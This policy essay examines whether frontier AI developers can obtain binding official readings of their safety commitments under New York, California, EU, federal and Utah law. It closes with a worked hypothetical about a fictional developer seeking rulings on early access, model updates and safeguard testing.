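Removing names from a ruling about a frontier AI model would hide little, because there are only a few frontier developers, and they announce their releases and publish reports on their models' capabilities. If a California official wrote about an unnamed company that released a coding model in February 2026 and rated it "High" in cybersecurity, anyone who followed the industry would know it was OpenAI. Under the Senate committee's test, the official would have to delete the date, the type of model and the rating too, since the "appropriate community" would be other AI developers. Readers would then have trouble telling which facts the ruling depended on.

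Some facts would also be dangerous to publish. A useful ruling on safeguards would describe which attacks got through, how often, and what the model then did, and criminals could use this as easily as other developers. An official can't disguise a test result the way the IRS disguises a sum of money, because the conclusion may depend on the exact score. Delaying publication by 120 days would help only if the developer had fixed the weakness by then, and other companies' models might still share it. The CFTC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publication of no-action, interpretative and exemption letters and other written communications*, restricts the release of trade secrets and customers' names. A state could treat test results in the same way, but outsiders would then have to trust the official's judgment. A ruling on whether paid early access counts as "deployment" would be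 much easier to publish, since it would mostly describe customers, prices and contract terms.

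## Can a frontier developer obtain a binding reading of its safety commitment today?

At the end of 2026, no authority seems to offer frontier developers a reading of their safety frameworks that would bind the officials who can penalise them. In New York and California, one office receives the developer's filings and another, the attorney general's, decides whether to sue. Even a well-informed answer from the first office might not protect the developer from a lawsuit by the attorney general.

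| Law | Who can penalise the developer | Closest thing to an individual reading | Would it bind that authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general | Declaratory ruling by the office that takes filings | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Declaratory decision by a state agency | No agency clearly has the power to issue one |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Commitments that the Commission makes binding | Yes, but only once it is considering action |
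| Federal law on deceptive claims | FTC | Advisory opinion on a public statement | Yes, if the commissioners issue it, until they revoke it |
| Utah's rules for AI products | State agencies | Regulatory mitigation agreement | Yes, for the agencies that sign |

### New York's two offices

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained at the time that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53.

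The amendments did little to clarify the terms at issue here. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" much as California does, including the "primary purpose" exception, and still leaves developers to decide when a model has been "substantially modified".

If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious the violation is. The attorney general can seek the same penalties over a missing document, an unreported safety incident or a misleading statement about the framework. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

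Developers report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. They send it reports of safety incidents, quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and a statement of who owns the company. They also pay DIGIT's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

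DIGIT can make rules to implement the act, but it can't penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. After a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that its ownership statement is missing or false, and recover unpaid fees. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) describes the same division of powers.

Both offices are still hiring. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) doesn't list answering developers' questions among the office's duties. On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will investigate violations, supply technical expertise and draft policy proposals,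 but doesn't mention advising companies before they act.

The act provides for one individual arrangement between a developer and DIGIT. A large developer can ask DIGIT to accept its risk summaries on a different schedule, which takes effect if DIGIT agrees. DWT suggests that developers consider asking. The agreement only covers when the summaries are due.

### Would a New York declaratory ruling help?

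New York's general law on administrative procedure lets anyone petition a state agency for a declaratory ruling on how a statute or rule applies to a particular person or set of facts (section 204, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Declaratory rulings by agencies*). The ruling binds the agency unless a court changes it. The agency may later change its position, but not retroactively, and it must make the ruling public.

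This is firmer protection than an IRS private letter ruling gives, because in New York the legislature itself has forbidden retroactive changes.

A state appeals court enforced the prohibition in March 2024, in a case about the sale of a power plant to a cryptocurrency miner. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2024), the court held that the Public Service Commission had no power to modify its initial ruling, because section 204 allows only prospective changes. It also held that the ruling was final as soon as the commission issued it, so the environmental groups that opposed it could go to court at once. A developer with a New York ruling would have a firm answer, but its critics would have a final ruling to challenge, which outsiders usually lack when federal staff issue a no-action letter.

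An agency may rule only on a statute or rule "enforceable by it". DIGIT enforces the duty to file an ownership statement and pay fees, while the attorney general enforces the duty to follow a framework. If a developer asked DIGIT whether its safeguards satisfied its own promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, DIGIT could reply that it had no power to rule.

Section 204 lets an agency answer questions about law it can enforce, and the legislature gave enforcement of the part at issue to someone else. The developer could make a reasonable but weaker argument that "statute" means the act as a whole, so it is enough that DIGIT enforces some of it. In support, the developer could point out that the legislature gave DIGIT the task of implementing the whole act and that DIGIT can write rules on any part of it.

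The question of whether paid early access counts as deployment has a better chance of being answered. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing its ownership statement, and DIGIT does enforce that requirement. Suppose a company trains and runs its model entirely in California and gives ten paying customers in New York early access. Whether the company has to file may depend on whether that access counts as deployment, so DIGIT would have to interpret "deploy" to decide.

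That ruling would bind DIGIT on the filing. Under section 204, however, a ruling binds only "the agency" that issues it, so the attorney general could still sue over a late transparency report and argue that the same access was a deployment. A company that had already registered would also have trouble explaining why it needed the ruling.

In such a lawsuit, a judge might give weight to DIGIT's answer because the office administers the act, and the developer could argue, as PHH did, that it had no fair notice of a stricter reading. But PHH had relied on the department that was enforcing the statute at the time, and DIGIT has never had an enforcement role for frameworks.

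A developer could instead petition the attorney general, who can enforce the act. But section 204 applies only to an "agency", which Justia's *Definitions* (2020) defines as a state body or officer with legal authority to make rules or to make final decisions in adjudicatory proceedings. The attorney general makes rules in other fields, such as the sale of condominiums. Under the RAISE Act she doesn't make rules or final decisions, and she has to ask a court to impose a penalty. Her lawyers could therefore argue that section 204 doesn't apply to her here.

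Even if it does, she could decline, because an agency "may" issue a ruling but doesn't have to. Section 204 sets a deadline of 30 days, or up to 60 if the agency's rules provide for it, but only for petitions about whether the agency should take some action under a rule. A petition about how a statute applies to a set of facts has no deadline, so a developer couldn't count on an answer before its launch date.

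Each agency must also publish a procedure for petitions. Justia's *Nature of remedies*, for example, contains the New York Department of State's procedure and notes that a person may also raise the same legal question in an agency hearing or in court. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to adopt a procedure for AI developers, but it couldn't use that procedure to give itself the attorney general's power to bring a case.

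### California's missing agency

California also splits these roles between two offices. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.law, allows only the attorney general to sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and risk summaries. DWT points out that California, unlike New York, didn't give the office in charge a general power to make rules, so no official can settle the meaning of "deployment" by rule.

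California has a procedure for advance rulings, called declaratory decisions. According to Justia's *Declaratory Decision* (2010), a person may ask an agency how a statute, regulation or earlier decision applies to specified circumstances. The subject must lie within the agency's "primary jurisdiction", which means roughly that the agency would normally decide it. A declaratory decision has the same binding effect as the agency's other formal decisions.

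An agency has 60 days to respond to an application. It can issue a decision, set the matter for further proceedings, promise a decision by a stated date or decline in writing with reasons, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. If it does nothing in that time, this counts as a refusal. The applicant can't ask a court to review a written refusal. An agency can also adopt a regulation that exempts it from the procedure, under another provision on FindLaw.

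The 60-day limit would suit an AI developer fairly well, but it is hard to see whom the developer would ask, because SB 53 gives no agency primary jurisdiction over whether a company has followed its framework. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't decide that question. The attorney general enforces the law by taking the company to court, where a judge decides.

Attorneys general in both states write formal legal opinions, but not for companies. In California, legislators, state agencies and certain local officials may request them. In New York, the attorney general gives formal opinions to state officers and departments, and informal ones to local governments' lawyers. A developer could try to persuade the Office of Emergency Services or DIGIT to request an opinion on its behalf. The opinion wouldn't bind a court, but an attorney general would find it awkward to sue a company for relying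 on it.

This route is slow and uncertain. The office that received the developer's request would have to consider the question worth asking, and the attorney general would probably avoid a question about a company under investigation. The opinion would most likely discuss the law in general terms. That might be enough to settle whether paid access can ever be "for the primary purpose" of evaluation, but it wouldn't help much in determining whether one company's safeguards were good enough.

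*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats several basic choices under SB 53 as still open, including how detailed a framework should be. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which may help the state with such questions. But even an expert official there couldn't promise that the attorney general would read a framework the same way.

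### Asking a judge

A developer that wants a binding reading could ask a court for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to pay. Courts in both states can issue one, and it would bind the attorney general as a party to the case.

Courts require a real dispute, though, and generally refuse to advise on events that may never happen. A developer would be in the strongest position to get a ruling if the attorney general had already threatened to sue. By then the developer would probably have released the model, and a contested case could easily outlast the model. The developer would also have to argue in public that its safety promise was narrower than critics thought.

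A company can also negotiate with the attorney general once an investigation has begun. New York law lets her accept a written promise to stop the conduct, called an assurance of discontinuance, instead of suing. A settlement can spell out what a vague commitment requires from then on, but only after the alleged violation and usually on terms the investigator prefers.

### What the good-faith exception protects

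Both states forbid a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added this exception while debating SB 53 and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

An official letter would be useful evidence even if it bound nobody. Suppose DIGIT wrote that a developer's early access programme didn't look like deployment, and the developer then announced that it had complied with its framework. If a court later disagreed with DIGIT, the developer could use the letter to show that it had honestly and reasonably believed its announcement. The letter would help only if the developer had described the facts fully to DIGIT.

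The exception covers only what a developer says. It doesn't excuse a developer for failing to publish a required report or for breaking its framework. In the same example, the attorney general couldn't penalise the developer for its announcement but could still sue over the unpublished transparency report. The letter might then help persuade the judge that the violation was minor, which could reduce the penalty because its size depends on severity.

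This limit matters in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's explanation of what "in conjunction with" meant could help defend its public statements about compliance. If the phrase required the extra safeguards, an honest misreading wouldn't excuse their absence, though it might reduce the fine.

Independent auditors may eventually provide similar evidence. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models, StateScoop reported. A proposed successor to New York's law would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised. But if the dispute is over what the promise meant, the auditor's view is still a private opinion, though more credible than the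 company's own.

### Illinois

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues count it among the laws that California inspired.

Under Illinois's general administrative law, an agency may choose to accept requests for declaratory rulings on statutes that it enforces. A developer would therefore need to check whether the office that can penalise it has adopted a procedure for these requests, and it has no right to insist on one. If only another office has one, the developer is in the same position as in New York. The agency must make its rulings available to the public after removing trade secrets, and nobody can appeal them.

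### Individual decisions under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the European Commission can both interpret a developer's duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine the developer. It enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to take measures, such as reducing a serious risk or withdrawing a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to address that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

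For example, the AI Office might think a developer's protections against hacking were too weak. The developer could offer to have two outside teams attack the model before each major update, and to hold back the update if either team got through. If the Commission accepted this offer, the developer would know exactly what it had to do, and the authority that could fine it would have closed the matter. This comes closer to a binding reading of a safety commitment than anything available in the United States.

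A developer can't simply apply for such a decision before a launch, because Article 93 applies only when the Commission is already considering whether to ask for measures. The article also doesn't say when the Commission may reopen a case. Under a similar procedure in EU competition law, the Commission can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitment or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. The Commission would probably want at least as much freedom to reopen a case about an AI model, but this is untested.

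A developer can request one kind of individual decision, a waiver of the AI Act's safety duties. As Kodama and Chen explain, these duties apply to any company that trains a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploys it in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts it. To get a waiver, the developer has to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. That would be difficult to show for one of the most capable models in the world, and a waiver would remove the duties without explaining what they require.

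Article 57 of the AI Act protects companies that join a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing an AI system before it goes on the market. If a company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. It remains liable for any harm its experiments cause to other people.

This is a strong promise, but the sandboxes are for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and national authorities run most of them. The obligations closest to a frontier AI framework apply to the underlying model, which the Commission supervises. The Commission proposal that led to the 2026 amendments to the Act included a sandbox run by the AI Office for some systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A developer could use such a sandbox to test a new agent or assistant, but the protection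 would cover only the testing period, not the later public release.

### Federal agencies

No federal statute requires an American developer to follow a safety framework, so no federal agency can say authoritatively whether a developer has done so. The FTC comes closest, because it can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

A developer planning to announce that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk could ask the FTC whether the claim would be deceptive. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for claims before making them, but judging that basis would probably take more investigation than the agency is willing to do for an advisory opinion.

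A more modest claim would have a better chance of getting an answer. The developer could propose to say that two outside teams attacked the model for 300 hours and found no general way around its safeguards. It could ask whether it would be misleading to omit that several narrow attacks succeeded. An official can answer that question from the wording and the test reports, without deciding whether the model is safe.

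Even a favourable opinion from the commissioners would restrain only the FTC. But it might help a developer in New York or California, since it would be good evidence that a statement about the framework was reasonable. For this, the developer would need to have shown the FTC the same statement it published.

Under 5 U.S.C. 554(e), federal agencies can also issue declaratory orders to "terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". These orders have the same effect as an agency's other orders. But an agency can issue one only about law that it administers, so no agency can currently issue one about a frontier AI framework. The export bureau, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, cannot use this power either, because Congress exempted export controls from this part of the administrative procedure law. The bureau does issue its own advisory opinions.

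Neither the testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order gives a developer a legal reading of its safety commitment. The center's researchers may know more than any other American officials about whether a developer's safeguards work, but the center can't penalise a company or promise that others won't. If its testing agreement allowed it, a developer could cite the center's findings as evidence that a safety claim was reasonable.

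Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI inside the Commerce Department. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer describes powers to evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but no procedure for answering developers' questions about their own commitments. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before an advanced model is released, so developers would get an official decision on each model. The FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would rely on other controls. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could still be sued in New York for breaking its safety framework, even if its model had been approved.

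Another federal plan might make rulings on state laws pointless. StateScoop reports that a coalition of state lawmakers opposes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would displace state AI laws. DWT also expects the New York and California laws to be prime targets for a legal challenge under a 2025 presidential order. A developer could spend months obtaining a ruling on SB 53, only for the statute to stop applying. It would lose little except the effort, and its framework might become a voluntary promise again.

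### OpenAI's request for a shortcut

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter proposing a way to avoid many of these questions. It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if the developer had signed a comparable set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

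This would have given developers a great deal of certainty, because whether a company has signed a document is easy to prove, and the attorney general would have had no reason to ask what "sufficiently minimize" meant. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that companies shouldn't have to file slightly different paperwork about the same risks with several governments.

But a company can sign a code without following it. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have depended on the European Commission or a federal agency to notice a violation and act on it. The Commission had not yet begun enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models, and the federal agreements were voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter, so the exception would have covered most of the companies that SB 53 was meant to regulate.

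California didn't adopt the proposal, but both states accepted a much narrower version for incident reports. New York's works as follows:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's.
2. A developer tells DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. New York treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty as long as it meets that standard, and the developer sends DIGIT copies of its federal reports.
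4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has broken New York law too.

DIGIT must revoke the regulation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. This approach avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's idea, because a developer gets credit for what it does and the state can still penalise the developer. The approach would be harder to use for frameworks. Two governments can easily compare a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, but they would struggle to say whether one company's "appropriate" safeguards were as strict as another document's "acceptable" risk.

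### Utah's agreements

In Utah, the officials who enforce the rules can make advance commitments to an individual AI company. A 2024 statute created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements with companies that want to try out an AI product. The state agencies that regulate the product take part, so the company gets a commitment from officials who have power over it.

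To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the product's likely benefits may outweigh its risks, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. The agreement lists the safeguards and sets limits, such as how many people may use the product and where. In return, the state can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before penalising it, or agree on when the company must compensate users. Under the 2024 statute, an agreement lasted up to a year and could be extended for another year.

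The first agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. Utah's rules on who may practise therapy were written for people, and the company couldn't be sure how regulators would apply them to software. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew prescriptions without them, and the trial excluded drugs that people often misuse.

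The Doctronic arrangement is sensible because officials couldn't have determined from a letter whether the system was safe enough. They let it start under supervision and required a specific amount of checking before it could work independently. A doctor would be there to catch any dangerous mistakes in the first few hundred renewals.

A Utah agreement changes what the state will do if a company breaks a rule, but it doesn't interpret the law. The company may finish the trial without learning what the rule requires of everyone else. The agreement also binds only Utah's agencies, so it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing or a federal regulator from intervening.

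They also don't deal with frontier AI frameworks. A California or New York official who wanted to copy them would need the attorney general to sign, and neither state's AI law provides for that. The method would also fit some releases better than others. A developer could accept a limit of ten customers and weekly reports during paid early access, but it couldn't release a model to hundreds of millions of people on those terms.

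## How could a binding reading of an AI safety commitment be made to work?

No American office can yet give a frontier developer a binding reading of its safety framework. Suppose that California creates a small office whose readings bind the attorney general. A fictional developer, Alder, plans to release a new model in six weeks and files a request.

### What Alder asks

Alder adapted its framework from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the example for any developer to copy, though it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels. In the example, a model reaches a danger tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must protect such a model from theft by most attackers and check the identity of customers who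 want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

Alder kept the tier but replaced the specific safeguards with looser wording, as many real developers do:

> Before we deploy a model that reaches the cyber tier, we will apply safeguards sufficient to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. When further training substantially modifies a deployed model, we will publish a new report on it.

Alder's new model solves 55% of the test problems, so it has reached the tier. In two weeks, Alder wants to sell early access to ten companies. Four weeks later it will release the model to everyone, then update it about once a month. Alder asks whether early access is deployment, which updates will "substantially modify" the model, and whether its safeguards are "sufficient".

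### Early access: a direct answer

On the definition question, Alder states that

- ten named companies will each pay $200,000 for four weeks of access
- they may use the model's output in their own products
- they must send Alder a weekly report on faults
- Alder will study how they use the model and may change it as a result.

The office can answer from these facts alone. It might write that the access is deployment, because the customers are buying a working product and would have reason to pay even if Alder learned nothing from them. It could add that the access would not be deployment if the customers paid nothing, used the model only to carry out a written test plan and kept none of the output. Officials would judge purpose from the price and the contract, so they wouldn't need to test the model or guess what Alder's executives intended.

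The answer would hold as long as Alder kept to the terms it described and added no customers. Alder could also rely on it for later models sold on the same terms, since the answer doesn't depend on what the model can do.

The office should say whether its reading of "deploy" applies to the statute, Alder's framework or both. Alder's framework doesn't define the word, so most readers would assume it has the statutory meaning. If it does, Alder must publish its transparency report and have its safeguards in place in two weeks, not six.

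A federal law might not remove the question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, defines "deploy" in almost the same way, including the exception for access whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation. It would let a developer delay its public report on a confidential deployment only if the deployment is confidential for security reasons and the Commerce Department gets the report first. Alder wouldn't qualify because its reason is commercial.

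### Later updates: a test with limits

Alder can't describe updates it hasn't made yet, so for the classification question it proposes a test. It gives the office the problem set, the tools the model may use, the computing time allowed for each problem and the model's current score of 55%.

The office could reply that an update doesn't substantially modify the model if all of these are true:

1. The score is no more than five points above the score in Alder's last published report.
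2. Alder has given the model no new tools and hasn't released its weights.
3. Alder has used less than a tenth of the original training computation on all updates since that report.
4. The test problems haven't leaked into the training data.

The comparison with the last published report matters because small gains can add up. Suppose each monthly update adds four points. The first takes the score to 59%, and Alder owes no report. The second takes it to 63%, eight points above the reported score, so Alder must publish a new report. If the office had let Alder compare each update only with the one before, the model could have gained 20 points in five months without a new report.

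The test also has to be large enough. If testers drew 100 new problems each time, an unchanged model would by luck appear to gain more than five points about one time in five. With 1,000 problems, this would happen about one time in a hundred. But timing even one expert on each of 1,000 problems would take roughly 8,000 hours of work. Reusing the same problems would reduce both the noise and the work, though it would make leaks more likely.

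These limits apply only to hacking. An update that left the hacking score unchanged could still make the model much better at biology, so Alder would need a similar test for each danger its framework covers.

The July bill would instead give the Commerce Department 180 days to write general criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. But the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Further training that only makes the model more capable doesn't clearly fit that definition, so developers would probably still have questions.

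### Safeguards: approval of a method

For the adequacy question, Alder describes a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, identity checks for security professionals who want fewer restrictions, and a team that monitors use. Alder also attaches its own test results, including the failures.

The office can approve a way of testing these safeguards, as the FDA does with drug trials, but it should decline to say whether they are "sufficient". For example, it could accept a plan in which three outside teams, knowing how the filter works, each attack the model for 200 hours. A team succeeds if it gets the model to complete any of 20 listed tasks, such as writing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. If a team succeeds, Alder must fix the weakness and repeat the test.

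Passing such a test gives only limited assurance. If 300 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, a million similar attempts by users would still produce almost 10,000 successes. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers who use a method the teams never tried.

If Alder ran the test as agreed and passed, the office's answer would therefore prevent the attorney general from later penalising it for having chosen a poor test. She could still act if Alder learned of a working attack and left the model as it was. The answer should state that the office has expressed no opinion on whether the model is safe.

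### When Alder would have to file

A Justice Department business review takes three to six months. If Alder's answers took that long, they would arrive seven to 20 weeks after the release. Alder needs the answer on early access four weeks before the release, so it would have had to file 17 to 30 weeks before the release.

Alder would have known much less then. The table gives a plausible guess at what a developer could tell the office at each stage.

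| | Six months before release | Three months before | Six weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | General plan for selling it | Draft contract | Customers, price and final terms |
| Later updates | Choice of test problems | Scores of an unfinished model | Nearly final scores |
| Safeguards | Types of safeguard planned | Working prototype and a test plan | First results from attacks on the model |

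Under METR's example, the developer would run lighter tests whenever the effective computing power used in training doubles, and again after each later phase of training. These tests would produce some evidence early, but the final model may behave differently from the version tested months earlier.

Recent releases have come faster than a business review. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Fable 5 about two months later, on 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and previewed GPT-5.6 less than five months later, on 26 June, and the numbering suggests other versions came in between. If Anthropic had asked a question about Fable 5 in mid-April, a reply after three to six months would have arrived between mid-July and mid-October. By then the company had released the model, withdrawn it on government orders and released it again.

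Officials can move faster when they want to. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The process took 12 days, but the public never learned what standard the model had met.

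A developer could avoid most of the delay by asking its questions at different times. Alder could ask about early access as soon as it had a draft contract, and wouldn't need to ask again for the next model. It could agree on the test for updates once and use it until it became outdated. Only the plan for attacking the safeguards has to fit a particular model, and Alder could file that three months before release, when it has a prototype.

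If Alder waits until six weeks before release, the office could probably answer the question about early access within two weeks and approve a test for updates within a month. It could also approve the plan for testing the safeguards within a month, but that would leave only 12 days to run the attacks, fix any weakness and test again. Since early access counts as deployment, the safeguards would be due before the office had replied about the plan. Alder would have to delay early access or go ahead without an approved plan.

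### Published proposals

The main proposals from 2025 and 2026 would waive rules, test models or license releases, but none would set up a procedure for telling a developer what its own safety commitment means.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for federal regulations to be waived or modified. The law firm Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* compares this to a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion. According to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, companies that agreed to reduce risks to consumers and safety could get two-year waivers, for up to ten years in total.

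The chip designer Arm supported the bill because a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supported it. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would let large companies "experiment on the public" and would grant waivers automatically when an agency failed to act (Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*). Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass" because companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else (Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz proposes program to waive federal regulations*).

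The SANDBOX Act wouldn't help Alder, whose duty to follow its framework comes from state law.

After Anthropic announced Mythos, the debate turned to checking models before release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued for voluntary vetting, partly because the president's legal authority to require it was unclear. The June executive order took this approach, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the export controls on Anthropic turned it into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The center doesn't oppose restrictions on dangerous models, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let the courts review the restrictions.

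Others prefer a mandatory check. Sexton (2026) argued in *Check Before Launch* that the United States already regulates many products before they reach the public, and that AI's ability to help with cyberattacks is no longer theoretical. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the administration's interest in screening models and suggested requiring models to pass an evaluation as a condition of federal contracts.

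In September, six companies signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the pledge as keeping the country on a path of self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will also have to decide what vague promises mean.

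In Congress, much of the disagreement has been about state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state AI laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

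The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on private organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to verify the largest developers' safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, but competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes can. The July version would also have blocked state rules on frontier safety frameworks, which would have made Alder's request in California pointless. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would not block those state rules.

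*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) prefers the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies, but notes that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. A state office like the one in the example could probably open sooner.

### Who should sign

The office's technical staff should draft each reading, and the attorney general should have to sign it so that it binds her.

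Developers may then be reluctant to describe a weak safeguard to the attorney general, who can fine them. Crypto companies stayed away from the SEC for much the same reason. The legislature could reduce this fear by barring the attorney general from using a request as evidence, while still letting her prove the same facts from other sources. A developer that lied in its request would lose this protection.

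Under federal law, a binding reading may need more than one official's signature. Under the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the US attorney general could sue a developer, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive its incident reports. A reading signed by one of them wouldn't bind the others unless Congress made it binding on them. The bill did address one problem that Anthropic faced in June. If a federal official restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the restriction would be unenforceable unless it followed the bill's emergency procedure.

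The technical office also needs some independence from politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That rule would have mattered for Anthropic, which has been fighting the Defense Department in court this year.

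### How fast, and for how long

A fast procedure could produce careless answers and favour companies with large legal teams. The office could limit the procedure to questions that officials can answer from documents, such as Alder's question about early access. For other questions, it could promise to tell the developer quickly whether it expects to answer before the release. Knowing that an answer won't come in time would still help the developer decide whether to delay.

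If the office misses its deadline, its silence shouldn't count as approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan in which federal evaluators must test every frontier model, but a developer may release its model if the evaluators don't finish in time. Such a check works only if the evaluators have enough staff to finish on time. In a voluntary procedure, a late answer does less damage, because the developer has no more protection than if it hadn't asked.

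How long a reading lasts should depend on the question it answers. A reading of what "deploy" means can stand until the law changes. One that sets a test for updates might expire after a year, and one that approves a way of testing safeguards by attacking them might expire after six months. The office should reopen a reading sooner if the model gains a new ability or someone shows that the test misses an important kind of attack.

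A developer could fairly complain that it would lose its protection just when it needed that protection most. The office can partly answer this complaint by making a withdrawal apply only to future conduct, as the IRS usually does. If researchers break Alder's safeguards in May, Alder shouldn't pay a penalty for having relied on the approved test in March, but it should have to respond to the new attack at once.

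### What the developer must report

A reading can become wrong when the facts behind it change, so Alder should have to report such changes to the office. But Alder would decide which changes were important enough to report, and it would have a reason to decide that few were.

The office can reduce this discretion by listing the events in the reading, just as an advance pricing agreement lists its critical assumptions. For Alder, the list might include a new tool, a score above the limit, an eleventh early customer and any successful attack. If Alder failed to report one of these, it would lose its protection from the day the event happened.

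The July bill's rules for verifiers provide a possible timetable. A verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The developer would then have seven days to say how it would respond, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. This could take three weeks, and a published attack can spread in a day, so the office should suspend its approval of a test as soon as it learns of a serious failure and settle the details afterwards.

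### What to publish, and who may use it

The office should publish each reading with its reasons, but a detailed account of which safeguards failed could help attackers. If the office lets developers redact whatever they like, the public may learn nothing.

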